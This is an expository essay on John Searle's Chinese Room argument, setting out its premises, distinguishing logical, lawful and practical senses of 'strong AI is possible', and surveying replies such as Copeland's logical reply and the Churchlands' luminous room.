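# Refuting the Chinese Room and Establishing Strong AI: What Each Requires

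## The Chinese Room and the claim it attacks

The Chinese Room is an argument in the philosophy of mind, published in 1980 by John Searle (1932–2025), an American philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room and follows a program by hand. The program is so good that the person's written answers pass for those of a native speaker. Because the person still understands no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program or machine.

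Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have disputed that conclusion ever since. By 1991 the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. The dispute tends to mix two questions: whether Searle's argument works, and whether a programmed machine could understand anything. It is easy to mistake an answer to the first for an answer to the second.

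### Schank's programs and the two kinds of AI

Searle had in mind the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who in the 1970s built programs that took in a short story and answered questions about it. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives two examples of such stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. In the other, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, readers answer "no" for the first story and "yes" for the second, although neither story mentions eating. Schank's machines could print the same answers.

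They did it with scripts, which are stored outlines of what normally happens in familiar situations. *What Makes SAM Run?* (Lehnert, 1975) lists going to a restaurant, watching a football game, taking a bus and paying bills as typical cases. SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, was the Yale program. In a simple restaurant script, the customer sits down, reads the menu, orders, eats and pays. People who tell stories leave out most of these steps because everybody knows them. A customer who ordered, was happy with the food and tipped well presumably ate it, and the program can use its stored outline to fill in that step.

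Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, wrote that the program SAM "is capable of using scripts to understand". If "understand" is read modestly, the program is a model of understanding, useful in the way a computer model of the weather is. Searle called this view weak AI and did not object to it. Strong AI is the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", so that a machine with the right program literally understands the story. Searle thought its supporters also claimed that the program explains how people understand stories. In a footnote he added that he was not attributing either claim to Schank.

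The word "strong" describes a claim about minds, not how capable a system is. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs. In the radio lecture *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, Searle (1984) recalls asking him which beliefs his own thermostat had. McCarthy named three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that the temperature is fine. He was making the kind of claim about minds that Searle objected to, about a device that can do almost nothing.

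### Inside the room

Searle imagines himself in the room as the operator, who follows the program by hand. He reads English but knows no Chinese, and he doubts that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles.

Somebody gives him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with further rules for which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone. In the 1984 version, a typical rule is to take a "squiggle-squiggle" sign out of one basket and put it next to a "squoggle-squoggle" sign from another.

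The people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call what the operator hands back "answers" and the English rules the "program". He never learns these names. The room therefore reproduces Schank's set-up, with a man in place of the computer.

Searle then supposes that the programmers become so good at writing rules, and the operator so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The operator now passes the Turing test in Chinese, but he still has no idea that any of the symbols are about hamburgers. (Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, proposed in 1950 that a computer should count as intelligent if it can pass for a human in written conversation.)

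Summaries often omit that the operator also receives stories and questions in English and answers them. His answers in the two languages look equally good to an outsider, but he knows what the English words mean and only matches shapes in Chinese. Understanding therefore can't consist in giving good answers. Searle argues that it can't consist in running a program either, because the operator has everything a program could give him and still doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so if he doesn't understand Chinese by running it, neither does the computer.

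Searle made a weaker claim against the idea that programs explain human understanding. He thought the room showed that a program is not sufficient for understanding. He allowed, as an empirical possibility, that a program might be part of what happens when a person understands English, but insisted that nobody had given a reason to believe it.

The mechanics of the story predate 1980. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a program in plain English that a person could carry out step by step without knowing the rules of chess or even that the symbols were chess moves. In "The Game", a 1961 Soviet short story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. There is little doubt, then, that someone can run a program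 without understanding what it does, and the controversy is over what follows from that.

### Understanding, meaning and function

Critics told Searle early on that "understanding" is vague, that it comes in kinds and degrees, and that borderline cases are partly a matter for decision. He agreed but thought this was beside the point, because his argument needs only clear cases of understanding and of its absence. He understands English stories well, French ones less well, German ones even less, and Chinese ones not at all. His car and his adding machine understand nothing, and he held that the same is true of the programmed computer. Understanding in this sense means grasping what words or situations mean. Whether it also requires consciousness is disputed. Searle's later writings tie the two together, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly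 support that step, and someone could hold that a program creates understanding without creating experience.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. A belief about Paris and a desire for chocolate both have it, but a vague anxiety about nothing in particular does not. An intention to do something is just one example, since it is about the intended act. Searle often states his conclusion as the claim that no program by itself gives a system intentionality.

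In this debate, syntax covers the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, while semantics is what the symbols mean. A computer rule might say that when the machine is in a certain state and finds a certain mark on its tape, it must erase the mark and move one square to the left. Nothing in the rule depends on what the mark stands for. Programmers write 0 and 1, but for the purposes of the rule these are only numerals and do not stand for numbers. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, illustrates this with a bored operator who decides to treat his Chinese symbols as moves in a game of chess, while an onlooker at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. The operator shuffles the symbols in the same way under all three readings.

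Functionalism is the general theory of mind behind strong AI. Functionalists hold that something is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Similarly, anything that holds a door open is a doorstop, whether it is made of brass or rubber. A creature with no neurons could therefore have beliefs if its parts played the right roles. Computationalism is the form of functionalism on which the relevant roles are computational. Almost any material can carry out a computation, so computationalism implies, as Searle often stressed, that a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would have a mind if it ran the right program.

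### The argument as premises and conclusion

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. An argument is therefore unsound if it has a false premise or if its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises.

The narrow form of Searle's argument stays close to the story of the room. Slightly simplified from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it goes like this:

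1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for conversing in Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese by doing so.
3. So strong AI is false.

The argument works by counterexample. Premise 1 treats strong AI as a claim about every system that runs the program, and premise 2 describes a possible system for which the claim fails. Nobody has ever run such a program by hand. A merely possible exception doesn't refute a claim about what usually happens, or about the machines that happen to exist, but it does refute a claim about what must happen. This is why Searle insisted in 1990 that, according to strong AI, a machine with the right program *must* be thinking, because running the program is all there is to thinking. The argument has less force against weaker claims in favor of machine understanding.

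A second possible weakness in the argument is the word "system". Premise 1 is about whatever runs the program, while premise 2 is about the operator, so the conclusion follows only if the two are the same.

In the 1984 lecture Searle gave the argument a more abstract form, which mentions neither Chinese nor a room. Reordered and lightly reworded, the premises he used are:

1. A computer program is defined entirely by its formal, or syntactic, structure.
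2. Minds have contents; that is, they have semantics.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So no computer program is by itself sufficient to give a system a mind.

Suppose a program were sufficient for a mind. Minds have contents, so the program would also be sufficient for contents. But a program is only syntax, and syntax is not sufficient for contents, so a program is not sufficient for a mind. This argument is valid, provided that "program" means the same thing throughout. That condition matters because a program written in a book and a program running on a machine are different sorts of thing. Strong AI is about running programs, and it is less obvious that those are only syntax.

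(Searle's lecture has a further premise, that brains cause minds. The conclusion above doesn't need it. He uses it to infer that anything else which caused minds would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's.)

Most of the dispute is over premise 3, and Searle's reasons for believing it shift somewhat. In 1984 he calls it a conceptual truth and treats the room as a parable that reminds people of something they already knew. In 1990 he says the room "demonstrated" it, though he adds that at one level it is true by definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports the usual understanding, that the thought experiment supports this premise. If premise 3 rests on the room, any flaw in the room is also a flaw in the 1984 argument, but if it is a conceptual truth, that argument could survive a complete refutation of the thought experiment.

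### If the argument fails

The many replies to Searle differ in how much they concede. Some critics agree that the operator understands no Chinese but say that something else in the room does, either the whole system of man, rules and paper (the systems reply) or a distinct mind that the running program creates. Others concede that nothing in the room understands Chinese but say that a different machine would, such as a computer that controls a robot body with cameras and arms, or one that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. Critics who concede nothing argue that our intuition about such a strange case is unreliable, that the operator might understand Chinese after all, or that we credit other people with understanding based on their behaviour and should do the same for the room.

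Even if one of these replies refutes Searle's argument, his conclusion that strong AI is false could still be true, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, someone might argue that dolphins are mammals because they live in the sea and everything living in the sea is a mammal. This argument is valid but has a false premise, since cod live in the sea and are not mammals. Someone else might argue that dolphins are mammals because all mammals breathe air and dolphins breathe air. Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since lizards also breathe air and are not mammals. Dolphins are mammals even though both arguments fail, and showing that they are requires evidence about dolphins themselves, such as how they feed their young.

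Searle never denied that machines can think. He counted human beings as machines, and in 1990 he wrote that he had not tried to prove that a computer cannot think. He was attacking the narrower claim that a program is enough for thought. If his argument fails, what does that show about whether machines can understand?

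## What "strong AI is possible" can mean

The meaning of "strong AI is possible" depends on which machines the claim is about and what "possible" means. Someone who says it may be making a bold claim about programs, or may only hope that somebody will one day build a mind by some means. At the end of his 1980 paper, Searle goes through four questions that he thought people confuse, and he answers yes to three of them.

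### Where Searle said yes

Could a machine think? Yes, because Searle counted human beings as machines, a machine being any physical system that can perform certain functions.

In 1980 Searle said that a man-made machine could think, assuming that somebody could build one with a nervous system sufficiently like ours, down to the axons and dendrites (the branches through which neurons send and receive signals). His reason was that duplicating the causes will duplicate the effects. In his 1984 chapter *Can Computers Think?* he asked whether a machine that matched a human being molecule for molecule could think, and answered "in principle at least, trivially yes".

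Searle thought Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff from ours. He compared this to the question of whether something with a chemistry unlike chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis, and said only research could settle either question. By 1990 he was also discussing silicon chips and vacuum tubes, writing that it might turn out that nobody can make a thinking machine out of them, but that we don't yet know. He did require a thinking machine to have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. Similarly, an electric engine needs at least the power output of a gasoline engine to drive a car as fast, but it doesn't have to work the same way inside.

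Even the "trivially yes" is open to dispute. The philosopher Fred Dretske came to hold that beliefs require the right history, through natural selection or learning. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of you. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske's view implies that the copy only appears to have beliefs. A factory-made duplicate would presumably also lack beliefs until it had learned something.

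Searle thought that the question "Could a digital computer think?" also had a trivial answer. In a loose sense, a digital computer is anything that can be described as running a program. Brains qualify, and so does the pen on Searle's desk, which can be described as running the program "Stay there". Brains being computers in this sense doesn't show whether a laptop could think, so from here on "digital computer" means a man-made machine built to run programs.

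Searle asked whether something could think *solely* because it is a computer with the right program. He called this the right question and answered no. Critics at Berkeley had offered what he called the many mansions reply, that engineers will eventually build devices with whatever causal processes a mind needs, and that this will be artificial intelligence. Searle had no real objection, except that the reply gives up the precise thesis that mental processes are computations over formally defined elements and redefines artificial intelligence as whatever produces a mind.

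### Four kinds of possibility

The word "could" is ambiguous as well. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of possibility, and an argument that establishes one kind may not establish another.

Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, which rules out a married bachelor. Water without hydrogen is logically possible, since chemists could not have worked out what water is made of by logic alone. Many philosophers nevertheless think that water could not have lacked hydrogen, because a liquid without it would be something else, even if it looked and tasted like water. If they are right, water without hydrogen is logically possible but metaphysically impossible.

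Metaphysical possibility concerns how things could have been, given what they are. On the usual view, it allows for different laws of nature. A spaceship that overtakes light in empty space is metaphysically possible if physics could have been different, but it is naturally impossible because the actual laws forbid it. A crewed flight to another star breaks no law of nature, so it is naturally possible, although nobody can do it at present. A crewed flight to the Moon is practically possible.

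Practical possibility implies natural possibility, which implies metaphysical possibility, which implies logical possibility. The reverse implications fail, as the examples of the starship, the faster-than-light ship and the water show. Necessity has corresponding kinds. Something is metaphysically necessary if it holds in every metaphysically possible situation, and naturally necessary if it holds in every situation that the actual laws of nature allow.

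### Four claims about machines

Let *P* stand for a program and *x* for any physical system. R(*x*, *P*) means that *x* runs *P*, and U(*x*, *P*) means that *x*'s running *P* gives rise to understanding. The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for all", → means "if … then", and □ means "it is metaphysically necessary that".

The strongest claim is program sufficiency:

∃*P* □ ∀*x* (R(*x*, *P*) → U(*x*, *P*))

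The claim is that there is a program such that running it necessarily gives rise to understanding, no matter what runs it. Because "there is" comes before "necessarily", the same program has to work in every possible situation. "Gives rise to" leaves open who does the understanding, which could be the machine, a larger system that contains it, or a mind distinct from both.

Strong AI in Searle's sense includes this claim and goes a little further, since it says that understanding is nothing more than running the right program. One possible exception is therefore enough to refute it. Searle argued this way in his 1980 reply to his critics, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He said that intentionality can't consist in running a program, because an agent could run the program and still lack the right kind of intentionality.

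Lawful sufficiency replaces □ with □ₙ, which means "in every situation that the actual laws of nature allow":

∃*P* □ₙ ∀*x* (R(*x*, *P*) → U(*x*, *P*))

"Strong AI is possible" can mean that, under the laws of nature in our universe, some program produces understanding wherever it runs. The same program might not produce understanding in a universe with different laws.

For the two remaining claims, let C(*x*) mean that *x* is a digital computer, A(*x*) that *x* is an artefact, and M(*x*) that *x* understands or sustains a mind that does. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ◇ₙ means "the actual laws of nature allow that". Computer understanding is then:

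◇ₙ ∃*x* (C(*x*) ∧ M(*x*))

Some digital computer could understand, perhaps only with the right body, history or hardware. Artefact understanding is weaker still:

◇ₙ ∃*x* (A(*x*) ∧ M(*x*))

Some man-made thing could understand, whether or not it computes anything.

### Which claims imply which

Program sufficiency implies lawful sufficiency, because every situation that the actual laws allow is possible. Lawful sufficiency implies computer understanding, provided that the actual laws allow some digital computer to run the program. If a program were too big for anything in our universe to run, it would be only vacuously true that everything here that runs it understands. In what follows, *P* is always a program that a digital computer could run under the actual laws. Computer understanding implies artefact understanding, because digital computers are artefacts.

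None of these steps works in reverse. If someone built the artificial body with artificial neurons that Searle had in mind in 1980, and it understood, artefact understanding would be true. But the body wouldn't be a digital computer, so its success wouldn't show that a digital computer could understand.

Computer understanding could also be true while lawful sufficiency is false, and some philosophers have held roughly this combination. Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, agreed with Searle in 1980 that running the same program as a brain is not by itself enough for having the brain's beliefs. He thought a computer could still have beliefs if it had the right causal connections to the world, as defenders of the robot reply maintain. Dretske's view is similar, since a machine might acquire the right history by learning, which a fresh copy of its program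 on another machine might lack.

A single computer that understood would therefore establish computer understanding, because whatever is actual is possible, but it would not establish program sufficiency. Its understanding might also depend on its hardware, its cameras and arms, or the years it had spent talking to people. In the extreme case, the program would contribute nothing to the understanding. Its builders could test some of these explanations by running the program on very different machines without the body or the history. If all of them understood, that would be good evidence for lawful sufficiency, though it would all come from one universe with one set of laws.

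No experiment could distinguish lawful sufficiency from program sufficiency, so the difference is easy to miss. Suppose a basic law of nature connects running a certain program with understanding, much as other laws connect mass with gravity. Every machine that ran the program would then understand. In a universe without that law, a machine could run the same program without producing any understanding. An engineer has little reason to care about such a universe, but a philosopher who wants to know what understanding *is* does, because strong AI says that understanding consists in running the program, not that a further law connects the two.

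Refutations carry over in the opposite direction from proofs. A proof that no artefact could understand would refute all four claims, but refuting program sufficiency would not refute the other three.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Program sufficiency | For every program, a metaphysically possible system that runs it without giving rise to understanding | An argument that running some program guarantees understanding in every possible situation |
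| Lawful sufficiency | For every program, a system of this kind that the actual laws allow | Good evidence that the actual laws connect some program with understanding wherever it runs |
| Computer understanding | A reason why no digital computer could understand, whatever its body, history or hardware | One digital computer that understands, or an argument that the laws allow one |
| Artefact understanding | A reason why nothing man-made could understand | One man-made thing that understands, or an argument that the laws allow one |

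The words "for every program" make the first two claims harder to refute than they look. If the operator runs one program without understanding Chinese, and nothing else in the room understands it either, that program is not sufficient for understanding, but another might be. Searle therefore needed his example to generalise. He said that the operator can have "any formal program you like" and will still understand nothing. He applied the argument to Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program ELIZA and Terry Winograd's language program SHRDLU as well as to Schank's programs, and to every simulation of the mind by a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Some critics, including Sprevak (2007), have questioned whether a man in a room can run every program. If he can't, this version of the argument doesn't apply to the programs he is unable to run.

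### What a sound Chinese Room would leave standing

If the argument is sound and generalises to every program, then program sufficiency is false, provided the room is metaphysically possible and not merely free of contradiction. Whether we can learn that the room is metaphysically possible from how easily we imagine it is a separate problem. It doesn't matter that the room is impossible in practice, or that the operator probably wouldn't live long enough to finish a conversation.

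The room also refutes lawful sufficiency, but only if it is consistent with the laws of nature. One requirement is that those laws allow the operator to run the program. He could perhaps do so with paper, patience and a line of successors. Searle's later variation, in which the operator memorises everything and works in his head, is more doubtful. Searle claimed that the man could even carry out in his imagination all the neuron firings of a Chinese speaker's brain, but this may well take more memory than a human brain has.

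The laws must also allow the program to run without any understanding arising, which is harder to check. Someone who believes in lawful sufficiency thinks the actual laws rule this out. If you picture the room with no understanding anywhere in it, you may be picturing a universe with different laws, as you do when you picture a ship overtaking light.

Searle's own wording fits more than one kind of possibility. In 1984 he called his conclusion "a purely formal, or logical, result". In 1990 he wrote that, "barring miracles", nobody could run a car on a computer simulation of burning gasoline or digest pizza by running a simulation of a stomach. That qualification limits the claim to what the laws of nature allow. In a 2002 essay in the collection *Views into the Chinese Room*, he said that the argument rests on two logical truths, that syntax is not semantics and that simulation is not duplication.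 The computer scientist William Rapaport replied in a review of the collection that one can deny both without contradiction. For instance, a photocopy of a book contains the same information as the book, so for information at least, a simulation can be a duplicate.

Searle also needs the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which does not follow from "syntax is not semantics." Having three equal sides is a different property from having three equal angles, but any triangle with equal sides also has equal angles.

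Computer understanding and artefact understanding remain possible even if Searle is right about everything so far. His 1984 chapter comes close to denying this when it says that digital computers have only a syntax, but it adds the words "insofar as they are computers". A real computer is also a physical object with electrical properties, a location and a past, and the argument doesn't settle whether those could give it understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia's overview goes further than Searle did, saying that he meant to show conclusively that digital computers can't understand language or think, "now or in the future". In 1990 Searle disclaimed any such aim and called the question of whether anyone could create a thinking system artificially "up for grabs".

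The overview conflates the denial that any program guarantees understanding with the denial that running a program ever produces it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, holds that in some possible worlds understanding emerges from complex manipulation of symbols. If so, the second denial is too strong as a claim about every possible world. Program sufficiency is a much stronger claim than Shaffer's, since it requires a program that produces understanding in all possible worlds.

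### Logical and empirical strong AI

In *A Chinese Room that Understands* (2002), the AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt distinguished two versions of strong AI, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Logical strong AI is the claim that a program that passes the Turing test will necessarily understand. They granted that Searle had refuted this. Empirical strong AI is the claim that a computer can be programmed to convincingly satisfy the ordinary criteria of understanding, which they thought his argument did not undermine.

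Logical strong AI is stronger than program sufficiency. If T(*P*) means that *P* passes the Turing test, it comes to this:

∀*P* (T(*P*) → □ ∀*x* (R(*x*, *P*) → U(*x*, *P*)))

Logical strong AI requires *every* program that passes the test to guarantee understanding, whereas program sufficiency requires only one program that guarantees it. If some program can pass, logical strong AI implies program sufficiency. The reverse doesn't hold, because one program might do whatever understanding takes while another passes by consulting something like a phrase book. Georges Rey, a philosopher who defends a computational theory of thought, uses this difference. His theory is about how a system arrives at its answers, so he doesn't have to credit everything that passes the test with thought. A refutation of logical strong AI could therefore leave program sufficiency intact. Searle needs the more general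 argument that no program is sufficient, whether or not it passes any test.

Empirical strong AI is close to computer understanding, since it requires only that somebody could program one suitable computer and doesn't cover every possible machine that runs the same program. The two claims still differ, because one is about satisfying the criteria of understanding and the other is about understanding itself. Simon and Eisenstadt narrowed the gap by insisting that nobody can settle the matter without a definition of "understand" that supplies a test. According to Rapaport, the tests they proposed included translation and answering questions in ordinary language. They also argued for a further claim, that existing programs already meet this standard.

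If passing such tests constitutes understanding, or is at least reliable evidence of it, then empirical strong AI would mean that computers can understand. Searle would have disputed the step from passing the tests to understanding. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to it, and that this would be reasonable as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would stop attributing a mind to it once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did.

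## What refuting the argument shows about its conclusion

A person can reject the Chinese Room argument and still believe that computers understand nothing. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad edited the journal that published Searle's 1980 paper, along with 27 commentaries on it, and followed the dispute for the next two decades. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001), he gave his impression, not based on a survey, that the overwhelming majority of participants thought the argument "dead wrong", even among those who agreed that computers can't understand.

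Searle's critics can consistently reject his argument without claiming that any machine understands anything. Some hold that his conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Others hold that the story of the room gives us no good reason to believe the premises, since our intuitions about such a strange case are very weak evidence.

### The cleaner and the company

The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* (1993), objects to Searle's inference from what is true of the operator to what is true of whatever runs the program. The operator is only one component of a larger system that includes the program and his paperwork, and what is true of a component need not be true of the whole. If a company's cleaner has never sold pyjamas in Korea, it doesn't follow that the company hasn't.

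Asking the system whether it understands Chinese can't settle the question. It would answer yes, in perfect Chinese, but the dispute is about whether to take such answers at face value. Copeland objects that asking the operator doesn't settle the question either.

Copeland's objection resembles the systems reply, but people who give that reply assert that the system understands. Copeland did not assert this, and he agreed with Searle that doing so without argument assumes what is in dispute. He even thought Searle's conclusion was true of Schank's program SAM, although he considered the argument for it invalid.

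He took the same position in a 2002 chapter, *The Chinese Room from a Logical Point of View*, where he called his objection the logical reply. The computer scientist Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, quotes him describing it as "a point about entailment" that involves no claim about whether the room understands. By 2002 he had replaced the cleaner in his example with a clerk who has no taxable assets in Japan, though the clerk's organisation may have some.

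Damper thought companies were a poor comparison, because the law creates a company that can own things so that it can act in place of a person, and nothing like that happens in the room. This is a fair point about companies, but it doesn't make the inference valid. Copeland needs only one case with a true premise and a false conclusion to show that a form of inference is invalid, and the case doesn't have to resemble the room in any other respect.

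Damper also thought that the logical reply was just a version of the systems reply, if we read the systems reply as the claim that understanding *could* reside in the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Copeland among the defenders of the systems reply. Whatever we call the reply, a critic can block Searle's inference by showing that the system might understand, given what we know about the operator, but defending strong AI requires showing that the system does understand, and that it does so because it runs the program.

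### The memorising operator

Searle answered the systems reply in 1980. He imagined that the operator memorises the rules and all the Chinese symbols, does the calculations in his head, and works outdoors instead of in the room. The operator still understands no Chinese, and nothing in the system is now outside him. Searle concluded that the system can't understand Chinese either, because it "is just a part of him".

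Copeland pointed out that this version of the argument is valid, but only with the help of two further premises:

1. The system is part of the operator.
2. If a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it.

Copeland calls the second premise the Part-Of principle and points out that Searle gives no reason to believe it. Taken literally, it is false, because one of your teeth can fit inside a matchbox even though you can't. A defender of Searle would presumably restrict the principle to mental abilities, so Copeland's counterexample involves a mental ability.

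Imagine that AI researchers kidnap a man and connect his brain to a keyboard and a screen. They install a program in a small area of his cortex without removing or damaging tissue, and the cortex has enough spare capacity that his own faculties are unaffected. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of what was and what will be the case. The researchers type in formulas, and proofs appear on the screen. The man watches without understanding any of it, so a part of him can prove theorems that he can't prove himself.

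Searle could reply that the man *can* now prove theorems in tense logic, since a part of him can. But the man sincerely denies it. If his denial doesn't count as evidence, then neither does the operator's denial that he understands Chinese, and Searle's argument depends on accepting that denial.

Another possible reply is that the principle holds for understanding, even if it fails for proving theorems. Copeland saw little hope in this. He thought the principle fails for any ability, as long as some part of a person has that ability and sends its output straight to the outside world. If the researchers could get the man's liver to work as a second brain, the liver might understand things that he doesn't. Searle can't easily object to this example, because he held that duplicating the brain's causes would duplicate its effects. He also saw nothing odd in saying that his brain, which is only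 a part of him, understands English.

Copeland's 2002 chapter has a less fanciful example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested that modules in our brains solve tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls. Most people who can catch a cricket ball couldn't solve a tensor equation themselves.

The Encyclopedia also mentions an idea that might help Searle. In a thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto has lost his memory and regains some abilities by writing things down in a notebook. If moving information out of the head can preserve an ability, then perhaps moving it into the head can too. The operator who memorises the whole system should then acquire any understanding the system had, and since he acquires none, the system had none. However, Otto can read his notebook and act on what he reads. The operator has memorised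 shapes and rules for handling them, and he can't use any of this to order a hamburger or find out what the conversation was about. The kidnapped man is in a similar position. Both have a new part inside them, but it isn't connected to the rest of their minds as Otto's notebook is to his.

Searle also considered the suggestion that the operator contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they are nothing like each other. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He thought the only reason to believe that the Chinese subsystem understands Chinese was that the operator could pass the Turing test. If an input, an output and a program in between were enough, he argued, all sorts of things that obviously have no mind would turn out to have one. Searle can reasonably demand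 evidence from people who claim that the subsystem understands, but this is no objection to Copeland, who doesn't claim that. And when Searle describes what the Chinese subsystem knows, he describes what the operator knows about it, so he still needs a principle that connects the operator's knowledge to the subsystem's.

Harnad dismissed hypothetical minds hidden inside the operator as "heroics". He thought they showed only that Searle's argument "is not a proof", and he still considered its conclusion the only plausible prediction from what we know. But Copeland's objection was precisely that the argument is not a proof, whereas Searle claimed in Scientific American (1990) that strong AI "admits of a simple and decisive refutation".

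Harnad does have a point, though, because an argument that fails as a proof can still provide some evidence. If the cleaner has emptied the company's bins for thirty years and has never seen a pyjama catalogue or a letter from Korea, we have some reason to doubt that the company sells pyjamas there. Similarly, somebody could admit that the operator's ignorance doesn't *entail* that the system understands nothing, and still find it hard to believe that a man and a heap of paper understand Chinese when the man alone doesn't. Searle found the idea so implausible that he was embarrassed to answer it at all. Critics have to attack this intuition itself to remove the support it gives his conclusion.

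### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), attack it with an example from physics. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Imagine that a contemporary objects with an argument modelled on Searle's:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are not sufficient for luminance.
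4. So electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light.

To support premise 3, Maxwell's critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, the moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should be full of light, but anyone can see that it is pitch dark.

Maxwell's theory was nevertheless correct. The man moves the magnet too slowly to produce visible light, by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If he pumps it once a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, which is too long for a human eye to detect. The critic would probably answer that frequency is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything Maxwell's theory requires for light. If Maxwell had insisted that the room was luminous, but too faintly for anyone to notice, people in the 1860s would have laughed at him. He could only point out that premise 3 assumes what the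 critic has to prove, that the dark room is no evidence about the nature of light either way, and that physicists would need further research to find out what light is.

The Churchlands recommend the same response to Searle. They think his premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics provides about 90 percent of the support for his conclusion, and that the story of the room makes the premise tempting but doesn't show that it is true. They also list clever people who wrongly concluded that something was impossible because they couldn't imagine it. George Berkeley found it unintelligible that sound could be just compression waves in the air, and Blake and Goethe found it inconceivable that light could consist of small particles.

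Although the Churchlands reject Searle's argument, they agree with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They allow that his premise may be true, but think he can't know that it is. In 1990 they also thought the kind of program he attacked had poor prospects, because such programs did badly at tasks that brains perform quickly and easily. They expected more from machines with many simple units working in parallel, as neurons do.

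Searle adapted his argument to parallel machines by imagining a gymnasium full of people who pass messages to one another like neurons. The Churchlands calculated that a fair simulation of a brain would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. If somebody could assemble such a crowd, the Churchlands would assume by default that it could think. They said there was no guarantee that it would, but that nobody could rule it out in advance.

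The parallel proves that reasoning like Searle's can lead to a false conclusion, as it did about light, but it doesn't prove that his conclusion is false. That depends on whether computation is related to understanding as electromagnetic waves are related to light, which the two sides dispute.

### Slow rooms and conscious neurons

A man with a rule book would take an extremely long time to answer a question in Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the psychologist Steven Pinker (1997) thinks this slowness explains our intuition that the man's rule-following isn't understanding. Understanding is normally fast, so when Searle slows the computation down, we no longer recognise it as understanding, just as we don't recognise very slow electromagnetic waves as light.

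The philosopher Daniel Dennett considers speed more important than Pinker does. In 1987 he argued that it is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to protect itself is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complicated it is. Pinker thinks the room's slowness misleads us about whether there is understanding in it, while Dennett thinks the slowness may be a real difference that leaves the man unintelligent and a fast computer intelligent.

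If Dennett's point applies to understanding as well, it creates a problem for defenders of strong AI. The room and the fast computer run the same program. If the computer understands and the room doesn't, then running the program isn't enough for understanding, which is what Searle set out to show. Harnad made this complaint about everyone who tries to rescue the computational theory by saying that the computer runs the program the right way and Searle doesn't. A defender could avoid the problem by making speed part of what it takes to run the program. Otherwise the reply preserves the claim that some computers could understand, but gives up the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding.

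The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed with Dennett, arguing in 1989 that even extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The Encyclopedia adds that meeting extraterrestrials who thought a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. Searle's claim was about understanding, not speed. Maudlin's point counts against Dennett's version of the reply but not Pinker's, since a slow system might understand and still not seem to us to understand.

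In 1984 David Cole, who wrote the Encyclopedia's article, tried to counter the intuition with a thought experiment. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew that it was receiving chemicals from its neighbours, firing, and releasing chemicals onto other neurons. The neurons would find it hard to believe that together they were producing someone who understood English, but they would be, even if every one of them thought only in Chinese. Cole concluded that we shouldn't trust the intuitions that the parts carrying out a process have about what the whole process produces. The operator is one of those parts, and Searle invites us to look at the room from the operator's point of view.

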